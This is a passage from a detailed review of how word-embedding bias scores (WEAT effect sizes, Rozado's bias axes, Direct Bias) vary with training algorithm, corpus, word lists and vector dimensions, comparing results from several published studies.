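With GloVe, European American names are clearly closer to pleasant words than African American names. With CBOW and fastText, the scores are near zero and lean slightly the other way. Scores on the career–family test hardly change, ranging from 1.75 to 1.83. A researcher using the CBOW model would therefore have reported strong gender stereotypes in Wikipedia but no racial bias, and would have reported both with GloVe. The six near-zero scores are not independent results, because the three racial tests share names and attribute words.

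A fourth algorithm, Dict2Vec, adds dictionary definitions to the Wikipedia text. Its vocabulary lacks most of the names, but its effects on the five tests without names were all significant, with sizes from 1.30 to 1.69. Lauscher and Glavaš also replaced cosine similarity with Euclidean distance in the fastText model, and the results were almost unchanged.

The asterisk marking GloVe's 1.28 on the science–arts test as not significant is almost certainly a misprint. The text describes GloVe as biased on all ten tests, and the comparison of corpora repeats the score, rounded to 1.3, without an asterisk. GloVe's smaller effect of 1.16 on the mathematics–arts test, which uses lists of the same length, is also marked as significant. The paper's list of tests puts old people's names before young people's, which would reverse the meaning of the last row. But GloVe's 1.3 on this test with Common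 Crawl is close to the 1.21 in the 2017 study, so the calculation probably put the young names first, as that study did.

### The same algorithm on other texts

Changing the training text affects different tests than changing the algorithm does. The racial tests stay between 1.1 and 1.6 on all three texts, while the mathematics–arts test, which was stable across algorithms, falls from 1.2 on Wikipedia to −0.2 on tweets. A finding can therefore hold when the algorithm changes but not when the text does, or the reverse. Only the first two tests and the career–family test remain significant in every column.

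The GloVe model trained on tweets has the lowest score of the three GloVe models in every row, and Lauscher and Glavaš suggest that user-generated text may be less biased than an encyclopedia. The loss of significance in the last four rows adds only limited support for this, because those tests use six to eight target words per list, against 16 to 32 for the racial tests, and shorter lists need a larger effect to reach significance. The effect of 0.8 on the age test is not negligible, but eight names per list are too few to establish it. Of the four scores, only the one for mathematics–arts is close to zero.

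The drop could also have come from how rarely the test words appear in tweets. People probably tweet about *algebra* and *sculpture* less often than Wikipedia's editors write about them, which would make their Twitter vectors noisier. Lauscher and Glavaš don't report the size of the three corpora, so a reader can't tell whether the tweets contain less bias or less evidence about the test words.

The amount of training text can determine whether a bias appears at all. In *AraWEAT*, Lauscher, Takieddin and colleagues (2020) trained CBOW on Arabic news from eight years and ran a translation of the mathematics–arts test. With 300,000 sentences per year, they found no significant effect in any year. With a million, the effect was significant in three of the eight years, with effect sizes of 0.92 to 0.97. They also compared ready-made Arabic vectors from Wikipedia and Twitter, built with skip-gram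 and CBOW, and again found no more bias on average in the Twitter vectors than in the Wikipedia ones. But most of the gender effects were not significant for either source, so the Arabic comparison adds little to the English one.

Lauscher and Glavaš also changed the language, using fastText models of seven Wikipedias and translated word lists. The career–family effect was large in all seven, from 1.59 in German to 1.87 in Russian. The mathematics–arts effect ranged from 1.47 in Spanish to −0.88 in Turkish, where the arts were closer to male terms. Corpus size cannot be the main explanation for these differences. Lauscher and Glavaš expected smaller Wikipedias to contain less bias, and the two smallest, Croatian and Turkish, do have low averages. But German has the second-largest Wikipedia and an average almost as low as the Turkish one, and Turkish has the highest science–arts effect, at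 1.72. Translation changes the test words along with the text, so this comparison is less controlled than the one between English corpora.

### Why algorithms disagree about names

Lauscher and Glavaš suspect that the differences between algorithms come from how each one prepares the text. They suggest that fastText's use of word fragments makes it less sensitive to biased word co-occurrences. Their own results fit this explanation poorly, because CBOW uses no word fragments yet shows the same absence of racial bias. FastText also has a larger effect than GloVe on all six tests where fastText's effect is significant, so it is not generally resistant to bias.

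The CBOW and fastText models show no link between names and pleasantness in either the age test or the racial tests. Neither names nor pleasant words are a problem in themselves, because the models link men's names with careers and flowers with pleasant words. The training text may associate names with pleasantness only weakly, in which case the details of the algorithm could affect the result more.

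One such detail is how an algorithm handles rare words. Many of the African American names are probably uncommon in Wikipedia, whereas the career–family test uses frequent names such as *John* and *Lisa*. The differences between GloVe and CBOW could matter a great deal for a name that occurs fifty times and hardly at all for one that occurs a million times.

In *Calibrating WEAT Against Anisotropy*, Ono, Ross and Saiki (2026) ran the ten tests on the Google News vectors, which were also trained with CBOW but on far more text than the Wikipedia model. The three racial tests gave 0.67, 1.31 and 1.31, all significant. The last two scores also match in their GloVe model, although the attribute lists should differ, so they may be the same test run twice. CBOW can therefore produce the racial association, so its absence from the Wikipedia model must also depend on the text or the settings.

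Rarity doesn't explain everything, because the age test includes common names such as *Michelle*, and CBOW also misses the science–arts association, which Lauscher and Glavaš found with every other algorithm. The age test has also given inconsistent results on the same vectors. Ono and colleagues obtained 0.72 from Google News, while the 2017 study reported −0.08. Neither value is significant, but the gap of 0.8 shows that small differences in word lists or software can matter as much as the algorithm.

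Another possible cause is that in many models the vectors are spread unevenly across directions, so even random pairs of words have a positive cosine on average. Ono and colleagues measured an average cosine of 0.19 in a 100-dimensional GloVe model trained on Wikipedia and newswire, and 0.06 in the Google News vectors. A few directions with large variation can dominate the cosine. To correct for this, Ono and colleagues subtracted the average vector from every word's vector and rescaled the space so that the vectors varied about equally in every direction, a procedure called whitening.

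The first racial test fell from 0.95 to 0.24 in GloVe and from 0.67 to 0.22 in word2vec, and lost significance in both. The career–family test changed little, from 1.72 to 1.63 in GloVe and from 1.89 to 1.81 in word2vec. Racial scores may therefore depend heavily on a few dominant directions, which may differ between algorithms. In *The Undesirable Dependence on Frequency of Gender Bias Metrics*, Valentini and Fernandez Slezak (2023) found a related difference: GloVe tends to give rare words a female lean even when the text is randomly shuffled.

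The whitened scores are not necessarily the correct ones. Whitening clearly improved the match between GloVe's similarities and human ratings on three standard tests. For word2vec, the match improved slightly on one test and worsened slightly on the other two, but whitening still cut the mathematics–arts effect from 0.97 to 0.09. Ono and colleagues don't know why whitening reduces racial bias scores more often than other bias scores, and they advise reporting results both with and without whitening.

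Letter case and missing names could also explain the differences. Lauscher and Glavaš don't state whether each model kept capitals or how many of the names each vocabulary contained. The gaps in Dict2Vec show that the vocabularies differed.

The study's design can't rule out several of these explanations. The paper doesn't report the context window, the minimum word count or the number of dimensions, so some of the apparent effect of the algorithm may come from its settings. Lauscher and Glavaš also compared algorithms only on Wikipedia, and compared English corpora only with GloVe. They would have had to train CBOW on Common Crawl and the tweets as well to learn whether CBOW embeddings lack the racial association in general or only on Wikipedia. Someone repeating the study could train every algorithm on every corpus with the same settings, then rerun the racial tests using only names that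 occur more than a fixed number of times. If the algorithms then gave similar results, rare names would be the likely cause of the original differences.

Even a perfectly controlled comparison would not show which algorithm is right. GloVe may have detected a real association that CBOW missed, or it may have produced one that the text does not contain.

### Checking the result against an expected answer

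Agreement between models is limited evidence that they are accurate. Algorithms trained on the same text learn from the same gaps and repeated passages, so they can agree on a result that is an artefact of that text. A researcher who already knows from a source outside the embeddings what the result should be can check each model against it, and may find that every model is wrong or that the only model to disagree with the others is right.

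*Relating Word Embedding Gender Biases to Gender Gaps* uses official statistics for this purpose. It compares four algorithms, with the same context window, minimum count and dimensionality, on tweets from the 50 American states and Washington, D.C. It trains a separate model for every state with each algorithm and tests whether states with more biased language also have larger gender gaps. The table shows the share of variation between states that the bias scores account for in three statistics.

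| Words scored for gender bias | Statistic | Skip-gram | CBOW | fastText | GloVe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threat | Pay gap | 61% | 37% | 38% | 30% |
| Crime | Women among state legislators | 49% | 33% | 17% | 19% |
| Science and technology degrees | Women's share of mathematics and computing degrees | 30% | 28% | 26% | 30% |

The direction of each relationship is the same for all four algorithms, but its strength differs almost threefold in the second row. All the percentages are probably too high, because the researchers chose which words to keep in each list using the same states they then used to measure the fit. Skip-gram's lead is therefore weak evidence that it is the best algorithm. Still, the algorithms differ even with identical settings, and the differences are large for some word lists and small for others.

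Predicting the direction of a difference before measuring it is a more demanding test. For *No Word Embedding Model Is Perfect*, Spliethöver, Keiff and Wachsmuth (2022) collected 520,798 articles from 47 American news outlets, mostly from 2010 to 2021, and divided them into liberal, neutral and conservative sets using the outlets' ratings on the website AllSides. Psychological studies had found that conservatives report more prejudice against groups that challenge traditional values. The researchers therefore expected more bias against women, African Americans and Muslims in the conservative articles than in the liberal ones, with the neutral articles in between. One sentence in their paper reverses this prediction, but their scoring counts a higher bias value for the conservative articles as a success.

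They compared four ways of obtaining a vector for each word:

- word2vec, in its skip-gram variant
- FRAGE, which trains a language model while a second program tries to tell rare words from common ones by their vectors, so that the model learns to hide the difference
- BERT, a contextual model, after further training on the articles
- BERT without further training, with a word's vectors averaged over the sentences in which it occurs in the articles

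The study didn't include GloVe or fastText, so its results can't be used to choose between the algorithms that gave conflicting results on Wikipedia. The next table gives the WEAT effect size for conservative articles minus the effect size for liberal articles. A positive number matches the prediction. The second column shows how well each method's similarity scores correlate with human ratings of word pairs.

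| Method | Correlation with human ratings | Gender | Ethnicity | Religion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| word2vec | −0.03 to 0.07 | 0.38 | 0.04 | −0.60 |
| FRAGE | 0.46 to 0.57 | 0.13 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| BERT, further trained | 0.25 to 0.48 | 0.40 | −0.18 | −0.43 |
| BERT, averaged | 0.62 to 0.77 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.04 |

None of the four methods does well. FRAGE and averaged BERT get all three directions right, but their differences are tiny on a scale where the largest possible difference is 4. The other two methods produce larger differences, some in the wrong direction. The prediction about neutral articles is even less accurate, since the neutral score lies between the other two in only three of the twelve comparisons, fewer than the four expected from a random order.

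The word2vec result on gender is the second-best in its column, but this model's similarities have practically no relation to human judgement, so its bias scores probably mean little. A single correct answer is therefore not enough to judge a model by. Spliethöver and colleagues attribute the poor similarities to the limited amount of text. But FRAGE also learned from these articles alone and reached correlations around 0.5, so the training or evaluation of word2vec may instead have been faulty. In either case, the comparison provides little evidence about a word2vec model that works.

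The choice of method changed the scores more than the politics of the outlets did. For the same set of articles, the gap between the highest and lowest of the four scores ranged from 0.53 to 1.48. When the method was the same, scores for liberal and conservative articles differed by at most 0.60, and usually by less than 0.2.

The predictions may have rested on a wrong assumption about the news. The psychological studies measured people's attitudes, and a conservative newspaper may not express its readers' prejudices in words that WEAT can detect. Spliethöver and colleagues note that stereotypes in the news may be implicit and that fixed word lists can miss the terms one side prefers, such as *alien* for *immigrant*. They also gave every article its outlet's political label, regardless of topic. The predictions could therefore have failed because of the embeddings, the word lists or the assumption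 about the news. Checking only whether the models agreed would not have revealed a problem.

### Three downloaded files that agree

A study presented at the RANLP language-processing conference reached a more reassuring conclusion. Fersini, Candelieri and Pastore (2023), in *On the Generalization of Projection-Based Gender Debiasing in Word Embedding*, describe word2vec, GloVe and fastText as "consistent between them". They mainly wanted to know whether methods for removing gender bias work equally well on different models, but they also measured the bias before removing it. These are their WEAT scores for the original vectors, with male and female words as attributes:

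| Test | word2vec, Google News | fastText, Wiki-News | GloVe, Common Crawl |
|---|---|---|---|
| Career / family | 0.35 | 0.38 | 0.41 |
| Mathematics / arts | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.38 |
| Science / arts | 0.90 | 0.89 | 1.06 |
| Intelligence / appearance | 1.18 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| Intelligence / sensitivity | 0.91 | 0.45 | 0.69 |
| Positive / negative words | −0.40 | −0.32 | −0.42 |
| Men's / women's roles | 1.83 | 1.81 | 1.78 |

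Every test score has the same sign in all three files, and the files rank the seven tests similarly, with rank correlations of 0.86 to 0.89. However, the intelligence–sensitivity score is twice as large in word2vec as in fastText, and the mathematics–arts score is nearly twice as large in word2vec as in GloVe. The files are therefore consistent in the direction of the scores but, for several tests, not in their size. Fersini and colleagues never define how close the scores must be to count as consistent, and they report no significance tests.

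The agreement is also weaker on another of their measures, the correlation between the attribute words' similarities to men and to women. A correlation of 1 means both genders have the same pattern of associations. For career words, it is 0.98 in GloVe and 0.95 in fastText but only 0.71 in word2vec.

Fersini and colleagues reached a different conclusion from Lauscher and Glavaš mostly because they tested only gender and had no test of how pleasant people's names are. Lauscher and Glavaš also found similar results across algorithms on the gender tests, apart from CBOW's low science–arts score. Without the racial and age tests, they too could have called their models largely consistent.

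The two studies chose their models differently, so they also support different conclusions. The three downloaded files differ in both training text and algorithm, so their agreement is evidence for the direction of these gender associations. It isn't evidence that the algorithm has no effect, because differences in the text could have cancelled that effect out.

The career–family scores also depend heavily on the word lists. In the Google News vectors, this test gives 0.35 when male and female words represent gender, and 1.89 when Ono and colleagues use the first names from the original test. This difference within one file is about 25 times the difference between the three files in the table.

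## Comparing ready-made models, including the two GloVe Common Crawl versions

Three downloaded files and one kind of bias are too few to show which associations usually persist when the file changes. *Algorithmic Bias and the Biases of the Bias Catchers* (Rozado, 2019) compares all seven of the older English files on 21 bias axes, which cover gender, ethnicity, sexual orientation, religion, age, wealth, looks and politics. This early version of *Wide range screening of algorithmic bias in word embedding models* gives separate figures for GloVe 42B and GloVe 840B.

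Each axis runs from one set of words to another, for example from *old* and *elders* to *young* and *youth*. Rozado took words that annotators had labelled positive or negative, projected them onto every axis, and correlated the labels with the positions. A positive correlation means that positive words tend to be closer to the second set than negative words are. The correlation doesn't depend on a model's scale, so it is easier to compare across models than a difference in cosine similarity.

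The correlation is also closely related to the WEAT effect size. If the lists of positive and negative words are equally long, and one treats them as the two target lists, then

correlation = d / 2

A correlation of 0.5 therefore corresponds to an effect size of 1.

### Which axes agree in all seven files

The table gives the correlations for 17 of the axes, leaving out four of the six political ones. Rozado calculated them with the 50 pleasant and unpleasant words from the 2017 WEAT study and rounded some of the negative values to one decimal.

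| Axis (first pole – second pole) | word2vec News | GloVe 6B | GloVe Twitter | GloVe 42B | GloVe 840B | fastText Crawl | fastText Wiki-News |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ugly – beautiful | 0.72 | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| Poor – rich | 0.61 | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.74 |
| Masculine – feminine | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.46 | 0.61 | 0.55 | 0.47 | 0.41 |
| Old – young | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.42 | 0.34 | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.41 |
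| Conservatives – liberals | 0.26 | 0.40 | 0.47 | 0.45 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.33 |
| Christian – Muslim | −0.6 | −0.59 | −0.4 | −0.6 | −0.5 | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| First names: European American – African American | −0.22 | −0.24 | −0.4 | −0.4 | −0.5 | −0.42 | −0.24 |
| White – black | −0.37 | −0.06 | −0.1 | −0.4 | −0.6 | −0.51 | −0.14 |
| Man – woman | 0.22 | −0.07 | −0.3 | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.11 | −0.08 |
| Father – mother | −0.05 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.23 | 0.14 | 0.35 | 0.13 |
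| Boy – girl | 0.04 | −0.14 | 0.09 | 0.41 | 0.24 | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| Male – female names | 0.14 | −0.15 | 0.08 | 0.24 | 0.29 | 0.61 | 0.06 |
| White – Hispanic | −0.26 | 0.04 | 0.19 | −0.3 | −0.3 | −0.2 | −0.21 |
| White – Asian | −0.16 | −0.08 | 0.14 | −0.3 | −0.2 | 0.15 | −0.16 |
| Heterosexual – homosexual | −0.34 | −0.04 | 0.04 | −0.1 | −0.2 | −0.36 | −0.26 |
| Religious – non-religious | 0.45 | −0.04 | −0.1 | −0.2 | 0.12 | 0.23 | 0.36 |
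| Republicans – Democrats | 0.16 | 0.22 | −0.1 | 0.22 | 0.41 | 0.61 | 0.40 |

The first eight axes have the same sign in every file. Two of them reveal little about social groups because their poles, such as *beautiful* and *ugly*, are themselves good and bad words. Any file that groups positive words together will produce a high correlation on these two axes, so they are more useful as a check that a file works.

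Results for the masculine–feminine axis also need careful interpretation. The correlations are consistently high, while those for *man* and *woman* scatter around zero. The adjective *feminine* probably occurs near descriptions of style and appearance, so its vector reflects those topics as well as attitudes to women.

The other nine axes change sign at least once, but most of the changes are small. With 50 words, a correlation has to reach about 0.28 in either direction to be significant at the 5% level, and none of the nine has both a positive and a negative correlation that large. More often, one file contains a clear association and another contains none. In fastText Crawl, for example, pleasant words lean strongly towards women's names (0.61) and Democrats (0.61), while in GloVe Twitter the values are 0.08 and −0.1.

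A high overall correlation between files can hide such differences. *Wide range screening* reports that the results of the seven files correlate at 0.77 on average and infers that the models independently capture similar associations. But the strong axes dominate this kind of correlation. Across the 17 axes in the table, GloVe 42B and GloVe Twitter correlate at 0.79, yet their results point in opposite directions on five. A researcher studying one group therefore needs the figures for that group's axis.

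### The list of positive and negative words matters too

Rozado repeated the analysis with 16 other lists of labelled words. The largest change came from replacing the 50 WEAT words with longer lists, such as the 3,623 words of the Harvard General Inquirer, a standard resource for analysing texts. This table gives averages over the seven files.

| Axis | 50 WEAT words | 3,623 Harvard words | All 17 lists combined |
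|---|---|---|---|
| Man – woman | 0.02 | 0.19 | 0.14 |
| White – black | −0.31 | −0.04 | −0.05 |
| European American – African American names | −0.34 | −0.14 | −0.17 |
| Christian – Muslim | −0.53 | −0.28 | −0.26 |
| Old – young | 0.36 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| Conservatives – liberals | 0.38 | 0.30 | 0.29 |

The white–black axis had the same sign in all seven files with the WEAT words, but its average was close to zero with the Harvard list. One possible reason is that *black* and *white* are also colours. English speakers associate black with death, dirt and bad luck, so a short list with several words for these things could produce a negative correlation without any reference to people.

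The result for names is more robust. It shrinks by half but stays negative with all 17 lists, ranging from −0.07 to −0.34. The Christian–Muslim result also has the same sign with every list.

With the longer lists, positive words lean slightly towards *woman* and *women*, a gender association that does not appear with the short list. *Wide range screening* finds a similar lean on most gender axes. The exception is the axis of men's and women's first names, where values are close to neutral in five of the seven files. GloVe Twitter is the only file with no apparent gender lean overall.

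The longer lists also make results more consistent across the files. With them, 14 of the 21 axes in Rozado's preprint have the same sign in all seven files. The axes whose sign still varies are mostly built from labels for ethnic groups and sexual orientations, and *Wide range screening* describes the results for both as mixed.

The choice of words for the poles had less influence. *Wide range screening* tested this by deleting a random quarter, half or three quarters of each pole's words, 500 times each. Deleting a quarter hardly changed the average correlations. Deleting half or three quarters often weakened them but rarely reversed them. However, the test only removed words from one researcher's lists, so it can't show what would happen if someone else represented the group differently.

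### GloVe 42B against GloVe 840B

The two Common Crawl files agree well on the short list. Their correlations have the same sign on 16 of the 17 axes, and differ by 0.10 on average. The exception is the religious–non-religious axis, at −0.2 in 42B and 0.12 in 840B, and neither value is distinguishable from zero with 50 words. The other large differences concern strength:

- White–black is stronger in 840B (−0.6 against −0.4).
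- Republicans–Democrats is stronger in 840B (0.41 against 0.22).
- Boy–girl is stronger in 42B (0.41 against 0.24).

With longer word lists, the correlations for the two files have opposite signs on three axes. Rozado's values for 42B and 840B are 0.07 and −0.17 on the white–black axis, 0.07 and −0.07 on the white–Hispanic axis, and 0.07 and −0.09 on the heterosexual–homosexual axis. All six are small, but a study that used only 840B could report a mild bias against Black people, while one that used only 42B could report a slight lean the other way.

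The pattern suggests that researchers can expect the two files to agree about strong associations, such as those with Muslims, old age and African American names. The files are not interchangeable for group labels such as *black* or *homosexual*, whose associations with positive and negative words are so weak that their sign depends on which file is used.

GloVe 840B resembles GloVe 42B only slightly more than it resembles fastText Crawl, which comes from another algorithm. The average difference across the 17 axes is 0.10 between 840B and 42B, and 0.11 between 840B and fastText Crawl. It rises to 0.19 between 840B and GloVe 6B, and to 0.22 between 840B and GloVe Twitter. Two files therefore seem to be more alike when they share web text than when they share an algorithm. Letter case may also contribute, since 840B and fastText Crawl keep capitals and the other three GloVe files do not. This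 comparison can't separate the effect of letter case from that of shared web text.

Standard quality tests give no clear reason to trust one GloVe file over the other, even though 840B was trained on twenty times as much text as 42B. According to *Wide range screening*, 42B matches human judgements of word similarity slightly better on all three tests, with correlations of 0.64, 0.74 and 0.40 against 0.61, 0.68 and 0.39 for 840B. The 840B file does better on grammatical analogies, and both files average 0.49 over nine tests of similarity and analogy.

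There is very little other direct evidence of how the social biases of these two files compare. The figures come from one researcher and one method, and they cover only associations with positive and negative words, so they don't show whether the files' associations with careers, crime or intelligence also agree. Both files are free to download, so anyone with a finding from one can test it in the other within an hour or so, which is better than relying on the average agreement.

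### Which algorithm looks least biased

Some researchers have tried to rank pretrained models from least to most biased. In *An Empirical Study on the Fairness of Pre-trained Word Embeddings*, Sesari, Hort and Sarro (2022) surveyed 37 publications to choose 15 public GloVe, word2vec and fastText models and four measures of bias. FastText was the least biased in 8 of 12 cases, and models with short vectors were more biased than those with long ones.

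A third of the cases therefore had another winner. The four measures define bias differently, so some disagreement is to be expected. Besides WEAT, they are:

- SemBias gives the model a choice of four word pairs and counts how often a stereotyped pair, such as *doctor* and *nurse*, is the best match for *he* and *she*.
- Direct Bias averages how far supposedly neutral words, such as occupations, lean along a gender axis in either direction.
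- The Embedding Coherence Test (ECT) correlates the ranking of words by similarity to men with their ranking by similarity to women, so 1 counts as no bias.

Two of these measures can rank the same models in opposite orders, as in this invented example. The entries are the cosines between the vectors for three occupations and the average male and female vectors.

| | Model A, male | Model A, female | Model B, male | Model B, female |
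|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occupation 1 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.22 |
| Occupation 2 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Occupation 3 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.22 | 0.20 |

In model A, every occupation is closer to men by 0.10, but the occupations are in the same order for both genders, so the ECT gives it a perfect score of 1. In model B, the gaps are at most 0.02, but the order for one gender is the reverse of the order for the other, so the ECT gives it the worst possible score, −1. If the male and female vectors are equally far apart in both models, Direct Bias is much higher in model A.

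Rankings also depend on which biases a study includes. Sesari and colleagues found fastText least biased in most cases, but in Lauscher and Glavaš's Wikipedia comparison it often had larger effects than GloVe. Across Rozado's 17 axes, the average absolute correlation is highest in fastText Crawl (0.41) and lowest in GloVe 6B (0.26). The other fastText file, Wiki-News, falls between them at 0.32. Two files from the same algorithm can differ almost as much as files from different algorithms, so it is not safe to choose a fastText file on the assumption that it will be less biased.

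### Where an axis puts its zero

A bias axis can mislead even when the word lists are sound. In some embedding files, nearly every word falls on the European side of an axis from African to European names, so finding *wealth* on that side is not by itself evidence of a stereotype.

In 2026, researchers built an axis with names from South Africa, Nigeria, Zimbabwe and Kenya at one pole and European names at the other. They projected 180 everyday words with no obvious link to race onto the axis in three models: Google News, fastText Wiki-News, and a word2vec model trained on 1.3 million South African news articles. They repeated the analysis 1,000 times, each time with a random 80% of the names.

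| Model | Average position of neutral words (negative = European side) | Pole that the axis exaggerated | Size of the imbalance |
|---|---|---|---|
| fastText Wiki-News | −0.31 | African, in 59% of repetitions | 0.07 |
| word2vec, Google News | −0.04 | African, in all repetitions | 0.53 |
| word2vec, South African news | −0.04 | European, in all repetitions | 0.58 |

Neutral words are closer to the European names in all three models, but the shift is large only in Wiki-News, where at least 99% of the neutral words fall on the European side. The researchers interpret this as a sign that texts treat whiteness as the unmarked norm, and suggest that Wikipedia's largely Western perspective strengthens the effect.

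The algorithm may also explain the difference, since the model with the large shift is fastText and the two with small shifts are word2vec. Word frequency has some effect too. When the researchers used rarer neutral words, the shift in Google News moved slightly towards the African side for most sets of names. The neutral words themselves are also questionable, because the five people who screened them hardly agreed on which were neutral.

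The last two columns of the table concern what the researchers call overshoot. A word's position on the axis is roughly its similarity to African names minus its similarity to European names, and one of the two can have much more influence on the result. Take three words with invented similarities:

| | Similarity to African names | Similarity to European names | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word 1 | 0.10 | 0.30 | −0.20 |
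| Word 2 | 0.20 | 0.31 | −0.11 |
| Word 3 | 0.30 | 0.32 | −0.02 |

All three words fall on the European side of the axis, but their positions differ almost entirely because of their similarity to African names. To measure this imbalance, the researchers calculated the share of the variation in axis positions, from 0 to 1, that each similarity explains on its own, and subtracted one share from the other. The imbalance in Google News was 0.53, with similarity to African names explaining far more of the variation than similarity to European names.

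Overshoot is largely a result of arithmetic. When one of two numbers varies more than the other, it explains more of the variation in their difference, whatever the numbers represent. Consistent with this, the pole with the more variable similarities was the exaggerated one in 87% of the researchers' comparisons. Overshoot is therefore weak evidence about racial attitudes, but it matters when comparing models. A word's position on the axis mostly reflects how close it is to African names in Google News, and how close it is to European names in the South African model. The position may therefore differ between the two models because the axis measures something different in each.

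A researcher can reduce the problem by projecting a set of neutral words and comparing the test words with the neutral words' average rather than with zero. Reporting each word's similarity to the two poles separately also helps. A shift that affects positive and negative words equally cancels out in correlations like Rozado's, but overshoot can still distort them.

### Which associations have been stable

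The best evidence of consistency concerns gender roles. In *Gender Stereotypes in Natural Language*, Charlesworth, Yang and colleagues (2021) trained their own vectors on seven collections of text, ranging in size from 2.1 million words of films and television for adults to 40.3 million words of books for adults. The collections also include speech by children with an average age of just under three, their parents' speech to them, and children's books published between 1820 and 1922.

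The tests measured whether women, compared with men, were more closely associated with home than work, arts than science, reading than mathematics, and good than bad. Gender stereotypes appeared in every collection of texts, and tests with more than 600 personality traits and more than 300 occupations also found consistent stereotypes. Because the collections share few authors, topics or habits of style, a quirk of one source is unlikely to explain the results.

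The study's word lists probably contributed to this agreement. Charlesworth and colleagues kept only words that occur in the children's speech, and they merged forms such as *running* and *ran* to raise the counts. Common words like *mommy* and *kitchen* have reliable vectors even in small collections. The main conclusions also held with longer lists of gender words from another study. The agreement is therefore good evidence for stereotypes expressed in everyday vocabulary, but it doesn't extend to tests that depend on rare names.

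These results qualify Rozado's conclusion that concern about bias against women in embeddings is probably exaggerated, which he based on positive words leaning towards female terms. A set of embeddings can place female terms closer both to pleasant words and to words about the home, so a pleasantness score isn't evidence against a stereotype about roles. Charlesworth and colleagues expected both associations, because psychologists have long found that people rate women as nicer than men but associate them less with careers.

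Results for race depend on how a study represents the group. African American first names lie closer to negative words in all seven of the common files. Lauscher and Glavaš found no such association in their CBOW and fastText models, which they trained only on Wikipedia. The association is therefore dependable in the large files most people download, but not in every model someone might train. Results for labels such as *black*, *Hispanic* and *Asian* change with the file and the word list, so they don't support a general claim about how English texts portray these groups.

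Age follows the opposite pattern, and common words are more reliable than first names. With words such as *old* and *young*, the association has the same direction in all seven files, with correlations of 0.24 to 0.42. With first names typical of old and young people, it disappeared in the second file of the 2017 study. However, *old* also describes worn-out objects, so part of the common words' association with negative words may have nothing to do with people.

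Associations of Muslims and of conservatives with negative words have also been stable across the seven files, but they have been studied less, and the evidence comes mainly from Rozado's lists. Associations with sexual orientation and lack of religion have not been stable. Someone who finds one of these in a single file should treat it as a result about that file until it also appears in others.

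## Changing the number of dimensions

A gap of 0.05 in cosine similarity can easily arise by chance in a 50-dimensional model and less easily in a 300-dimensional one, because unrelated vectors lie closer to right angles when they have more dimensions. The size of this effect follows from a short calculation. Take two vectors of length 1 that point in random directions, and rotate the space until the first lies along one axis. The cosine is then the second vector's coordinate on that axis. The squares of its *n* coordinates add up to 1, so each square averages 1/*n*. The cosine therefore averages zero, and

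standard deviation of a random cosine = 1 / √n

| Dimensions | Standard deviation | Average distance from zero |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| 50 | 0.14 | 0.11 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| 200 | 0.07 | 0.06 |
| 300 | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| 1,000 | 0.03 | 0.03 |

Real word vectors do not point in random directions, so the table is only a guide to scale. *Investigating the Frequency Distortion of Word Embeddings and Its Impact on Bias Metrics* (2022) compares random word pairs in embeddings trained on Wikipedia and finds higher cosines between frequent words than between rare ones. The shrinkage does occur in practice, however. In *Considerations for the Interpretation of Bias Measures of Word Embeddings*, Mirzaev, Schulte and colleagues (2019) sampled 1,000 word pairs and looked them up in the published GloVe files and in their own models. The average size of the cosine fell as the number of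 dimensions rose.

Raw gaps are therefore not comparable between embeddings with different numbers of dimensions. If all similarities shrank as much as those between random vectors do, a gap of 0.10 at 50 dimensions would become 0.04 at 300, even with the same training text.

### What the effect size corrects

The WEAT effect size is the difference between the two target sets' mean association scores, divided by the standard deviation of all the target words' scores. If every cosine shrinks by the same factor, the factor cancels out and the effect size stays the same.

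The cancellation fails when the gap and the standard deviation within each list shrink at different rates. Suppose both are 0.04 at 50 dimensions, which gives an effect size of 0.89. If the gap falls to 0.03 at 300 dimensions and the standard deviation falls to 0.015, the effect size rises to 1.41.

The division also doesn't remove distortions unrelated to scale. *Understanding Undesirable Word Embedding Associations* shows that in skip-gram models the effect size can be nonzero even when both target lists are unbiased, because cosines also depend on how frequent the attribute words are.

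### Gender bias along an axis

Mirzaev and colleagues studied Direct Bias, which measures how far neutral words lean along a gender axis on average. They trained skip-gram embeddings with different numbers of dimensions on a sample of 23,000 Wikipedia articles. Direct Bias fell steeply as they added dimensions, and it also fell in the published GloVe files. Direct Bias varied more with the training settings than with the corpus. In some cases, the ranking of corpora by Direct Bias also depended on the number of dimensions, most clearly for Twitter and Wikipedia.

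Mirzaev and colleagues attribute the decline to the geometry of cosines, not to a reduction in bias. Direct Bias is especially affected because it ignores the sign of each cosine, so random values add up instead of cancelling out. The 2016 paper that introduced the measure reported 0.08 for 327 occupations in the Google News vectors as evidence of bias. That is above the roughly 0.05 that random directions would produce at 300 dimensions, but at 100 dimensions they would produce 0.08 as well.

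The order of the occupations was much more stable than the size of their scores. Rankings from models with few dimensions agreed poorly with one another, but rankings from models with 128 or more agreed well. A claim that *nurse* leans further towards female terms than *commander* is therefore safer than a claim about how far either word leans. The threshold of 128 comes from one algorithm and a small corpus, so it may not apply to models trained on billions of words.

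The same geometry may partly explain why Sesari and colleagues found more bias in models with short vectors. One of their four measures, Direct Bias, would be higher in short vectors even if the associations were identical. The geometry doesn't explain results from SemBias and the Embedding Coherence Test, which depend on the order of similarities, not their size.

### Eight WEAT tests at seven sizes

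Because the effect size is less sensitive to scale, it allows a fairer comparison. Rai and Awekar (2024), in *Effect of dimensionality change on the bias of word embeddings*, trained word2vec (CBOW) and fastText on English Wikipedia from November 2022. They built a separate model at 20, 50, 100, 200, 300, 500 and 1,000 dimensions and ran eight WEAT tests on each. Three of the eight look like this, with the correlation column relating the score to the number of dimensions:

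| Test | Algorithm | Mean | Standard deviation across sizes | Correlation with size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers / insects, pleasant / unpleasant | word2vec | 1.12 | 0.55 | −0.85 |
| | fastText | 0.65 | 0.12 | −0.63 |
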